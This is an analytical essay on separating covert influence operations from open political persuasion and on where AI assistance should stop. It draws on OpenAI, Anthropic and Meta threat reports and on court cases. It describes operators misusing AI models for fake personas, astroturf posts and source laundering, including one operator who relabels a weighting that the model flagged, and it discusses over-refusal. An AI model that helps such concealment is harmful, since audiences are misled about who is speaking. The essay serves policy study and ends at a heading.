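# Telling covert influence operations from legitimate political persuasion and advertising: where AI assistance should stop

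## Covert influence, open persuasion and the AI model's part in each

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do about a public question through arguments, images or appeals. Political advertising is persuasion that somebody pays to place, such as a television spot or a sponsored post. Lobbyists, who usually work for a client or an interest group, try to persuade the legislators and officials who make a decision. Most of this is lawful and much of it is open, meaning that the audience knows who is speaking or can find out. Many countries require imprints or disclaimers, which state on a political message who published it or paid for it.

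An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do. Read literally, that includes every election campaign, so the important word is "covert". An operation is covert when it hides who is behind it, or that anyone organised it at all. In astroturfing, a familiar form, an organisation runs or pays for a campaign and makes it look like the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. *The Breakout Scale* (Ben Nimmo, 2020) gives a Polish example from 2017, in which an astroturfed Twitter network posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes accusing political protesters of astroturfing.

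Open and covert campaigners both now use AI models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can write, translate and analyse text. Each company publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may use its models for. It is difficult to write and apply these policies so that they stop covert campaigners without also stopping open ones.

### From troll farms to threat reports

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg organisation with links to the oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran the best-known covert operation of the 2010s. Its office staff posted under invented identities, and it took part in the Russian effort to influence the 2016 American election. Such offices came to be called "troll farms". By Nimmo's account, the IRA was obsessed with numbers, counting its daily posts and comments as well as the likes and retweets they received. It posted over nine million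 tweets between 2014 and 2017, more of them in Russian than in English.

OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse of its models in February 2024. That May, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations: two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one that an Israeli company ran commercially. All five mixed AI-generated text with older material, such as manually written posts or copied memes. By the time of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI had counted more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams and hacking. Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, covered a single commercial influence network. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine influence cases, whose operators include governments, state media, advertising and technology firms with paying clients, and an opposition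 movement in exile.

Troll farms still operate. In February 2026, OpenAI banned an account with ties to Chinese law enforcement. The user's requests had exposed an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, Taiwan News reported. Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, called such work "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). A Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 had local employees in Latin America who interviewed experts for a research centre, apparently without knowing it was a front. Its operators generated some fake material with AI but mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

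### Two companies' definitions

Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate the information environment with the intent "to deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what people perceive, believe or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive efforts to manipulate what the public thinks or sway political results "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Except for the word "deceptive", this is the definition OpenAI used in May 2024.

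Both companies treat deception as central, and both refer to someone hidden behind the message. Neither explains how manipulating an audience differs from persuading it, so in practice the distinction depends mostly on concealment.

The two definitions differ on whether concealment is necessary. OpenAI makes it a condition. Anthropic's definition says "typically", which leaves room for operations whose author is openly identified, and the "or" in "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" means it could cover distortion under one's own name. Part of this difference comes from what is being defined, since OpenAI is defining *covert* operations and Anthropic influence operations in general. But the difference also appears in the cases. Anthropic's nine include an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet who used Claude for tickers, captions and voiceover scripts, some of which were broadcast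 in Russia, although a state broadcaster's ownership is publicly known. Anthropic had other grounds there too, because the same group of cases involved passing Russian claims through chains of outlets so that they looked independently confirmed. The definitions also differ on what the actor hides. Anthropic lists coordination, which OpenAI leaves out. OpenAI lists intentions, which are much harder to establish because many honest advocates keep their motives private.

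Other writers define influence operations differently. Nimmo counts an effort as an influence operation if it relies "in part or in whole on covert activity", so one hidden element in an otherwise open campaign would be enough. The Atlantic Council (2021) defined *geopolitical* influence operations as those that a state coordinates or supports and that serve that state's interests. This definition doesn't require concealment, so it would include a foreign ministry's signed advertisements. It would exclude a private agency's smear campaign against a politician for a private client, because no state is involved.

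### The stages of a campaign

Whoever runs a campaign has to choose an audience, plan, write, publish, amplify and measure.

Choosing an audience means sorting people by place, age, loyalty or concern. Political parties do this with polling and electoral rolls. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysia, which Anthropic blocked in 2026, used census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Planning produces memos, calendars and lists of themes. Iranian state institutions had Claude draft operating manuals and timetables for spreading their posts. The next step is writing the slogans, articles and translations. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, used OpenAI's models to translate and edit articles, write headlines and turn news stories into Facebook posts, all of which press offices also do routinely.

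The two kinds of campaign begin to look different at publication. An open campaign publishes under its own name. By contrast, a French advertising agency described in Anthropic's report published through about 70 fabricated news sites with invented reporters. Amplifying a message, which means getting others to repeat it, can be innocent, as when a campaign asks supporters to share a post or pitches a story to a newspaper. In a covert operation, the "supporters" may be the operator's own accounts. The operator may also use source laundering, which means passing a message through apparently independent people or outlets until its origin is hidden. The last step is to measure the results with view counts and polls and report them to the client or boss.

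Covert operations have requested many of the same tasks that OpenAI permits for political campaigns. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to summarise research and polling, analyse data, write code, brainstorm slogans and draft speeches, and its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* adds everyday writing and translation. According to OpenAI, the five covert operations of May 2024 had asked for open-source research, summaries of social media posts, debugging, translation, proofreading, comments and articles. The few covert requests that did not overlap with the permitted tasks were for names and biographies for social media accounts, replies to the operation's own posts to simulate interest, and comments meant for accounts that hid their owner. The shared requests fall into what OpenAI called a "gray zone", where translating a text or building a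 website may be innocent or abusive depending on context.

Covert influence operations also overlap with commercial marketing. An operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comment, many of them praising a minister for stopping an electricity price rise. Anthropic found that the operator used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. The retail posts were astroturf too, so the case is limited evidence about honest advertising, but it shows that a rule written only for politics would miss the retail posts.

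Covert operators ask for translations, so a model that refused everything they ask for would also refuse a council candidate who wants her leaflet translated. That would be over-refusal, which means turning down a request that the model's own rules allow.

### What an AI company can see

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that operators mostly used the company's models in an intermediate phase, after they had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they released finished posts. Email and internet providers are involved earlier, and social media platforms later. A platform sees accounts, posting times and the audience's reaction, usually once the content is already circulating. The AI company may see the operator's instructions on whom the posts should reach, whose views they should imitate and what they should leave out. Anthropic says it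 loses visibility once an operation goes live and then depends on public research and data from other companies.

The International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel, shows the limits of what an AI company can see. OpenAI could see people using connections that disguised their location to prompt ChatGPT in Russian for social media posts promoting the institute, and asking it to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, so the investigators had to read them on the public site. Of the 36 articles they checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

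An AI company may not see the beginning of an operation either. The Kenyan operator had settled the core messages before opening Claude, and a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had done most of the planning offline. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators also use different companies' models at different points in their work. Each company therefore sees only part of the operation.

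Operators sometimes accidentally reveal what an operation achieved when they have the model write up their results. The Russian group of October 2026 did this at length, but its reports are poor evidence because, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for.

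### Measuring spread: the Breakout Scale

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an influence operation changed anyone's mind. Nimmo explains why with two rallies that the IRA covertly organised in Houston in May 2016, one against an Islamic centre and the other a counter-protest. Fewer than a dozen people came to the first and an estimated 60 to the second, and nobody was hurt. Outsiders cannot judge whether the rallies failed without knowing the organisers' aim, which may have been to get a photograph of Americans shouting at each other. Audience figures do not settle the question either. The estimate that 126 million Americans could have seen IRA content on Facebook leaves out other platforms, repeat exposure and the effect of fake accounts boosting the posts.

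His alternative is to track how far a message travels. An investigator finds the insertion point, the community where the operation first planted its material, and then looks for breakout moments, when people outside the operation carry it somewhere new. The investigator uses these findings to rate the operation from one to six.

| Category | What has happened | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
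| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | The Polish tweets of 2017, which died away within a couple of hours |
| Two | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese-government network whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | It reaches new communities on several platforms, but not the mainstream media | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
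| Four | Mainstream media carry it | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

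A rating describes an operation at one moment, and the operation can later move up or down the scale. A call for violence is rated Six as a precaution, even if few people hear it, which is why the sparsely attended Houston rallies received that rating. Hostile coverage also counts as breakout because it introduces the material to a new audience.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate their cases this way, though not always strictly. Anthropic gave a Three to a Bangladeshi fake-news network but found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts carrying its videos, which by Nimmo's wording makes it a Two. The scale also works better for operations meant to go viral than for those that are not, a limit discussed in *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. Testimony ghost-written for a United Nations session, for example, only has to reach the diplomats in the room.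 SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) goes further and argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened anyway, which spread cannot show. Nimmo claims only to approximate *potential* impact. He also designed the scale for any actor, including governments communicating officially, so a rating does not indicate whether a campaign was covert or honest.

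### Where a model might stop

Most proposals for deciding which requests a model should refuse use one of five features, and some companies also consider volume.

- Source: the model refuses to help hide or falsify who is speaking or who is paying.
- Coordination: it refuses to help groups of accounts work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing, which platforms call coordinated inauthentic behaviour.
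- Personas: it refuses to create invented identities, each with a name, biography and style, under which someone will publish political content as if a real person had written it.
- Content: it refuses to write claims that are false, or to fabricate documents, quotations and recordings.
- Targeting: it refuses some or all microtargeting, which means choosing or writing messages for individuals or narrow groups on the basis of data about them.
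- Volume: it refuses what OpenAI calls scaled campaign messaging, mass-produced or mass-distributed content for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even when the candidate signs it and every word is true.

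## Stopping at a hidden or false source

People judge a claim partly by who makes it. Residents who hear that a proposed mine is safe will want to know whether the speaker is a geologist or the mining company, and whether the company paid the geologist. A rule against hiding or falsifying the source would still let a model help with almost any political argument, whichever party or opinion it supported. An honest campaign could easily comply by putting its name on the message.

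### Why the sender matters

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on a decision that exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. An influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion offers people reasons and coercion takes away their options, but in both cases people usually know what is happening. People who know that somebody is trying to influence them can take that into account when they decide.

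The definition covers some hidden senders better than others. Someone reading an unsigned leaflet against a tax knows that the writer wants a "no" vote, but someone reading forty comments under a news story, all secretly written by one ministry, may not realise that anybody is campaigning. The comments also exploit a weakness that Susser and colleagues mention, the tendency to go along with what others seem to have decided. Their theory therefore gives a stronger objection to disguised campaigns than to unsigned ones. The theory is contested, since some philosophers think that an open guilt trip can be manipulative too, and if they are right, a rule about sources would miss some manipulation.

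American campaign law relies on a similar idea about audiences. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the non-profit corporation Citizens United released a film critical of presidential candidate Hillary Clinton in January 2008 and expected to offer it on cable television shortly before primary elections. Federal law restricted such corporate spending, so the group sued. In 2010 the Court struck down the limits on independent corporate spending but upheld, by eight votes to one, the rules requiring groups to say who was behind the advertisements and report the money. Campaign Legal Center's *The Second Part of the Citizens United Decision* quotes the Court's reason that disclosure lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". The Congressional Research Service also cites the Court's reasoning that such rules may burden speech but "impose no ceiling on campaign-related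 activities".

Other disclosure rules also leave the speaker free to make the argument. With some exemptions, the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register and to label the material they distribute. In the United Kingdom, paid online political advertisements have needed an imprint since November 2023, and so have some unpaid posts by parties, candidates and other campaigners. The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides tell people who recommend a product to disclose a payment that the audience would not expect. An EU regulation also requires labels on political advertising.

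A model's refusal restricts more than a disclosure rule does, because it withholds help with the message itself. The legal duty to disclose falls on whoever publishes or pays for the message, and it mostly applies at publication. A candidate's first draft of a leaflet has no imprint yet, so a missing imprint is very weak evidence of deception. A request to replace the real imprint with the name of a residents' group that had nothing to do with the leaflet would be much stronger evidence.

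### Does knowing the sponsor change minds?

Experiments only partly support the claim that audiences discount a message when they learn who is behind it. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed participants a real attack ad from a non-profit group and varied what they learned about the group's donors. Those who saw the donor information supported the attacked candidate more than those who did not, which suggests they discounted the attack. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers presented the information.

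Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter (2021) found in *Questioning More* that exposure to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, made Americans 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want their country to withdraw from its role as a cooperative global leader. The effect persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross (2020) found in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* that a label identifying RT's state connection could reduce the effect of a misleading election video, but only if the label was too prominent to miss.

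The studies used different messages and measured different opinions, so they do not show exactly when disclosure works. Viewers may learn more from seeing that donors have an obvious stake in a race than from seeing the word "Russia", or the RT material may simply have been convincing. The experiments compare audiences who learn about a sponsor with audiences who do not, but none gives its audience a false sponsor, such as an independent institute standing in for a government. Covert operators presumably choose a false sponsor because they expect people to trust it, so it could give them a larger advantage than these results suggest, but that is a guess.

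The case for disclosure depends only partly on these numbers. Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of hidden influence is to a person's autonomy. On that view, a voter can object to a concealed sponsor even if her opinion barely moved. Still, if disclosure often changes little, it is harder to justify refusing many legitimate requests in order to preserve disclosure.

### Unsigned political speech

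The main objection to a source rule is that anonymous political argument has a long and respectable history. James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published the Federalist Papers, their essays supporting the US Constitution, under the name "Publius". Their opponents used pen names too. The US Supreme Court cited this history in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), a dispute over a much smaller publication.

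In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets at a school meeting in Westerville, Ohio, opposing a proposed school tax. She had written them herself. Some had her name on them, while others were presented only as the views of "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS". Ohio law required a name and address on campaign literature. A school district official who supported the tax told her that the unsigned leaflets broke the law, and she handed out more the following evening. The tax passed on the third attempt. Five months later, the same official filed a complaint, and the state elections commission fined her $100.

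The Court ruled that the Ohio law violated the First Amendment. Nobody had suggested that McIntyre's leaflets were false or misleading, and Ohio had other laws against false campaign statements. The Court also doubted that her name would have told voters much. FEC's *McIntyre v. Ohio*, a summary by the Federal Election Commission, explains that a private citizen's name means little to a recipient who does not know her. But giving her name could expose her to retaliation. The summary quotes the Court's description of anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

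The ruling in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995) has limits. The Court treated naming the author of a handbill differently from disclosing the source of campaign money, because a spending report reveals less about a person's thoughts than a signed leaflet does, and disclosure of spending in candidate elections helps to deter corruption. Justice Ginsburg, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately that a state might still require speakers to identify themselves in "other, larger circumstances". Justice Scalia dissented, noting that every state except California had some version of the law. The case therefore protects an individual with a leaflet much more clearly than a well-funded organisation that wants to stay anonymous.

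A model that refused to write unsigned political texts would have refused to help McIntyre. It would also fail people whose governments punish critics. Hiding from an AI company or the police does not necessarily mislead readers. The operators at the Iranian institutions in Anthropic's report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers because Claude is not available in Iran, and a dissident in Tehran would need them for the same reason.

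### Withheld names and false names

The best reply to the objection is in a footnote of the McIntyre opinion, which quotes an earlier New York judgment. Readers of an unsigned text "can see it is anonymous" and take that into account, but a false source keeps them from knowing that the real one is missing. A model could therefore help with an unsigned leaflet but refuse to help attribute it to somebody who had no part in it.

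This works well for the clearest cases, but McIntyre's leaflet is a harder one. "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS" sounds like a group, but McIntyre acted alone, apart from some help from her son and a friend. A model that refused every request that might leave a false impression of the source would still refuse her. "Publius" was three people, two of whom had been delegates to the convention that drafted the constitution they were recommending. But readers could recognise a Roman name as a pen name, so they at least knew that the author's identity was hidden.

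A false impression matters more when it hides an interest that the audience would want to weigh. If McIntyre's neighbours had learned that the concerned parents were really one local woman, they would probably have read the leaflet much the same way. But they might have thrown it away if they had learned that it came from a private school hoping for new pupils.

A front group speaks publicly for a sponsor that prefers to stay hidden. A vague name, industry money and sincere members are not enough to identify one, because many real associations have them too. The group's description of itself is more useful. An energy alliance that lists its corporate members on its website has not misled anyone who looks, but one that was set up by a single electricity company and calls itself "a movement of local households" is misleading the public. A model could write either alliance's argument about energy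 prices but refuse to write the second alliance's "About us" page.

Disclosure law often doesn't account for this difference. Campaign Legal Center complains that after Citizens United, groups spent tens of millions of dollars on television advertisements without voters learning who had paid for them. A disclaimer can accurately name the group without revealing who funded the group.

Politicians routinely deliver speeches that ghostwriters wrote. Listeners may be mistaken about who chose the words, but they mostly care that the politician adopts those words and has to answer for them. For this test, "source" should therefore mean whoever takes responsibility for the message, not whoever wrote it. The same reasoning covers a candidate who asks a model for a speech and delivers it as her own.

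Ghostwriting becomes misleading when the audience values the signer's independence. Suppose a drug company drafts an article praising its product and pays a doctor to sign it. The doctor may agree with every word, but readers trust the article because they think it came from someone outside the company. A speechwriter's text serves the person who signs it, whereas this article uses the doctor's credibility to serve the company.

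Research on AI labels fits this view of authorship, at least for policy arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-generated messages about public policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

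AI labels may affect news differently from policy arguments. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found with 4,976 participants in the US and UK that an AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. This held whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers may expect a reporter to have checked a news story, whereas they can assess a policy argument on its merits. In both cases, an AI label does not reveal who commissioned the text, so it is a poor substitute for naming the sponsor.

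### An institute, a witness and a director

The International Burke Institute, the supposedly Israeli body that ChatGPT users in Russia promoted, is close to a pure false source. Its apparent authority came largely from other people's names and work. OpenAI found that its website copied articles and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts. It credited an article copied from the Migration Policy Institute to a supposed migration expert whose photograph was of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and criticised Western countries.

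Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current or former experts from her own organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being its partner. Meta investigated related Facebook and Instagram activity and found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic websites.

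OpenAI says that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but that it cannot tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute "strongly rejects" *Le Monde*'s portrayal of it as a fake think tank, according to The Jerusalem Post. Brandt notes that the institute's statement was unsigned and did not address UNICEF's denial. Even if the people in Israel were sincere, that would not explain the copied articles or the experts who had never heard of the institute.

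The operators' requests to ChatGPT were much less striking than the website. They asked for promotional posts and for replies to Substack users, which often ended by inviting the users to follow the institute. Any think tank might ask for the same. The operators also used ChatGPT to remove traces of Russian from their writing. Many honest people want help sounding like a native speaker, but this institute claimed to be based elsewhere, so the edits supported a false claim about its origin. A source rule could justify refusing those edits, but it would not have stopped the operators from copying the articles or listing the experts, since they did not need ChatGPT for either.

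The operation against the Muslim Brotherhood used false sources in a more formal setting. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A single actor created a front by copying the identity of a real Swiss organisation, and published state-written human rights reports under its name. The actor also borrowed the identity of a Sudanese human rights organisation and ghost-wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. The UAE was criticised over its conduct in Sudan, and under the instructions neither speech was to mention it.

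Speechwriting is routine at the United Nations, and leaving a country's name out of a speech is not deceptive in itself. These speeches, however, would have presented material from a party to the conflict as evidence from independent local witnesses. Omitting the name hid the real source, while the setting and the organisation's identity implied a false one. The operation also funded a network of about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts, whose "independence" an internal report called its "greatest strategic asset".

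Anthropic's account of what happened next is inconsistent. In its summary of trends, Anthropic says the ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but in the detailed case study it says it could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The evidence for the plan is much stronger than the evidence that diplomats heard the testimony.

The three Iranian institutions show why a rule against false signatures is too narrow. A planner at the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization wrote that the job of its cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director", meaning that the organisation would arrange for other people to tell its story. Anthropic found posts made to look like the work of foreign writers or independent news outlets, and hashtag campaigns that seemed to come from ordinary citizens. A content operation called Manjanegh ("Catapult")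 used dozens of activists to repackage the Iranian security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to those services. Another institution attributed false claims to American research organisations, including RAND and Brookings, during the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel.

The same accounts also produced openly official documents, including ministerial plans with government branding and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. A rule against hidden or false sources gives no reason to refuse those, but it clearly applies when an institution attributes its own words to RAND or an invented foreign writer. The hard case is a real foreign writer who already agrees with Iran and accepts some help. If an embassy sends him a briefing and he writes his own article, that is ordinary diplomacy. But if the embassy drafts the article, pays him and tells him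 to keep quiet about it, readers are missing important information about the source, even though the byline is genuine.

### Real commentators with undisclosed backers

In August 2025, WIRED reported on Chorus, an American programme that paid Democratic-leaning online creators up to $8,000 a month. The money came from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a progressive non-profit that does not have to disclose its donors. According to WIRED, the contracts barred creators from naming the funder and required them to get permission before using programme resources for content supporting or opposing a candidate. Creators in the programme denied that anyone controlled what they said.

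The other case concerns Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. In a September 2024 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that two RT employees secretly channelled nearly $10 million into the company, whose almost 2,000 videos had received more than 16 million YouTube views. According to the indictment, the commentators were told that their backer was a private investor called "Eduard Grigoriann", who did not exist. Prosecutors did not charge the commentators, several of whom said they had been deceived too.

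Everyone who appeared in the videos was real, and many of them may have believed everything they said, so a rule against invented names would not cover the videos. The Tenet case, as alleged, did involve a false source, but it was in the story told to the talent, not in the videos themselves. Chorus is closer to a case of withholding the source. Whether viewers had a false impression is arguable, because they knew the creators' politics but not that a programme was paying the creators. The clause on candidates gave Chorus some say over content, though a non-profit might also want such a clause to stay within the rules on political activity.

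A grant with no conditions might let a commentator make more of the videos she would have made anyway, while payment to take a particular position makes her closer to an advertiser. A viewer could reasonably want to know about either, and the case for disclosure becomes stronger as the sponsor gains control over what she says.

U.S. law clearly requires disclosure for only some paid political messages. The FTC's endorsement guides deal with products and services, so they do little about a creator paid to praise a policy. Federal campaign rules require disclaimers on online ads placed for a fee on somebody else's website or platform, but regulators have not clearly extended them to an influencer paid to post on her own account. Following the law is therefore not enough for a model that is supposed to protect audiences from hidden sponsors in general.

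An AI model can treat requests differently depending on whether they reveal concealment. A commentator who asks for a script about hospital closures gives the model no reason to suspect a sponsor, but a manager who asks for a contract forbidding commentators from revealing who pays them has described the concealment. Confidentiality clauses are common in business, so the model might reasonably draft the rest of the agreement and decline the clause that prevents disclosure to the audience.

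Operators ask models for this kind of paperwork. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts for staff whose work was presented as a local radio station's. The contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". He also had Claude create a system for scoring the staff's articles. Anthropic reports that when Claude flagged the political weighting in that system, he kept the weighting but gave it more neutral labels.

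### Should foreign or state backing count separately?

Some people would draw the line at foreign governments. Voters may reasonably object more to a foreign state secretly intervening in their election than to a neighbour doing so. States can also fund an operation for years, and some can punish critics. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says it aims to help others disrupt "foreign threat actors" who manipulate legitimate debates. Its first case is a network of Chinese origin that campaigned covertly against building data centres in the United States, which Americans were already arguing about.

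The word "foreign" is unclear in the rules of a company with customers around the world. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had run a secret campaign from 2020 until mid-2021 to discredit China's Sinovac COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos, many of them using a slogan that means "China is the virus". An American company looking only for operations foreign to the United States would miss this campaign, even though it was foreign to the Filipinos who read it.

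The company could define "foreign" in relation to the audience instead. That definition would cover the Philippine campaign, but also a signed article by an ambassador and a London charity's open appeal about famine in Sudan, neither of which misleads anyone about its source. It would also miss domestic deception. Anthropic found no evidence of foreign direction behind the Kenyan operator's fake grassroots tweets, and the fabricated news supporting Bangladesh's Awami League came from one person inside Bangladesh who, as far as Anthropic could tell, had no state backing.

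Refusing because of state backing alone has similar problems. Governments need to publish vaccine advice, translate speeches and explain their foreign policy, and a model can reasonably help. Under a test based on a false source, the model would help with this work but refuse to help with both the American accounts posing as Filipinos and the Emirati reports posing as the work of a human rights group. It also wouldn't have to guess a user's nationality, which would mean being suspicious of a Russian émigré's request because it was in Russian.

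A government connection is still useful to investigators because it may mean that the operation has more money or that the people it profiles are in more danger, and either would justify looking at an account sooner. Companies need to give the same priority to accounts linked to their own governments. None of the origins Anthropic names for its nine cases is in North America. This leaves open how an AI company would handle a covert campaign run by its own government, though it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored American operations, since it chose the cases as notable examples.

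## Stopping at coordinated inauthentic behaviour

A social media company may never find out who paid for a set of political posts, but it can sometimes see that one office runs forty accounts that appear to belong to unrelated people. These companies built their main rule against covert influence operations on this kind of evidence. Meta (called Facebook until 2021) removes such networks for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), whatever they post. An AI company that adopted the rule would help almost anyone write a political post but would refuse to help set up or run such a network.

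### What Meta's definition requires

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the policy behind these removals, defines CIB as "particularly sophisticated forms of Inauthentic Behavior where false identities are central to the operation". The operators must also "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". Inauthentic behaviour, the wider offence, is complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, groups or Pages (Facebook's public profiles for organisations and publications) controlled by the same person or people.

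Coordination here means shared control of accounts. A thousand volunteers who share a party's video at its request aren't coordinated in this sense, because each controls her own account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hoodwinked* (2020) quotes an earlier, looser wording about multiple accounts or Pages acting "in concert", which also fits the volunteers fairly well.

The false identities must be central to the operation. A campaign with two hundred real volunteers and one invented volunteer would probably not qualify, although Meta sets no threshold. Older versions of the policy referred to fake accounts. "False identities" seems wider, since someone can use a genuine account to run a Page that pretends to be a local newspaper.

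The network must also aim to deceive someone or to escape enforcement. Meta's current policy covers deception about the identity or origin of an audience or of whoever the accounts represent. An earlier version also listed deception about purpose, popularity and ownership. A network could break the rule by deceiving Meta without misleading any reader.

For years the definition also required operators to pursue "overarching strategic objectives" and to "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current definition has neither condition, so Meta no longer has to prove what the operators wanted. But it would now cover an elaborate network of fake restaurant reviewers, and Meta relies mostly on the phrase "particularly sophisticated" to separate CIB from lesser deception.

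Sophistication is an odd requirement because it measures the operator's skill more than the harm. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the Russian operation Doppelganger as high-volume and low-quality, with no attempt to build an audience. Meta still calls the operators technically sophisticated because of how they disguise themselves and avoid detection.

### How the rule developed

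Russia's effort to influence the 2016 American election exposed a gap in Facebook's rules. Many of the Internet Research Agency's posts were neither false nor hateful, so rules about content gave the company little reason to remove them. In *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, Camille François and Evelyn Douek say the policies that followed were a response to public and regulatory pressure over this "troll-shaped blind spot".

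In July 2018, Facebook shut down 32 Pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) without saying who was behind them. Alex Stamos, then its chief security officer, explained how difficult it can be to link such activity to a particular government or group (Facebook, 2018). Nathaniel Gleicher (2018), who led the enforcement, explained in a video that December what CIB meant and how it differed from "fake news".

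A month later, Facebook removed two operations from Russia. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*, said that they had used networks of accounts to mislead others about "who they were and what they were doing", and that Facebook was acting on their behaviour, not their content. Because this description includes "what they were doing", it would cover people who posted under their real names but hid a shared plan. Such a group would fit the current policy less well, because it no longer mentions purpose.

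Also in 2019, François distinguished manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, which people tend to conflate when they discuss disinformation. She observed that the American public had mostly worried about actors (who is a Russian troll?), technology companies about behaviour, and governments about content. Each needs different evidence, because an investigator has to trace an actor, observe behaviour and check content. François argued that campaigns often combine all three and that each needs its own remedy, not that behaviour could replace the other two.

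The definition in Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) required a network to depend on fake accounts and to be trying to manipulate public debate for strategic ends. The definition in Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (December 2025) used "false identities" instead of fake accounts and did not mention a goal.

Meta still publishes its takedown reports, but less often. According to Meta's list, they came out quarterly until May 2025. The next came seven months later, and Meta now calls them semiannual. The two reports of 2026 appeared in March and August. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that the company still aims for comprehensive coverage of the CIB networks it disrupts, but gives only highlights of its work on scams and drug cartels. The longer gaps matter because outsiders have few other sources this good. Josh Goldstein,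 a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, wrote that the reports "make some of the strongest attributions in the field", including to marketing firms.

Other platforms draw the line in different places. TikTok bans "covert influence operations", which it defines in terms close to Meta's as networks of accounts that work together to mislead people or TikTok's systems and to influence public discussion. Google has several relevant policies. YouTube has rules against spam, fake engagement and impersonation, while Google's advertising policy forbids advertisers to coordinate with others and hide who they are when the subject is political. X inherited a broader rule from Twitter that forbade people to coordinate with others, or pay them, to amplify content artificially, even if each person had only one account and nobody used a false identity.

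### Why judge behaviour?

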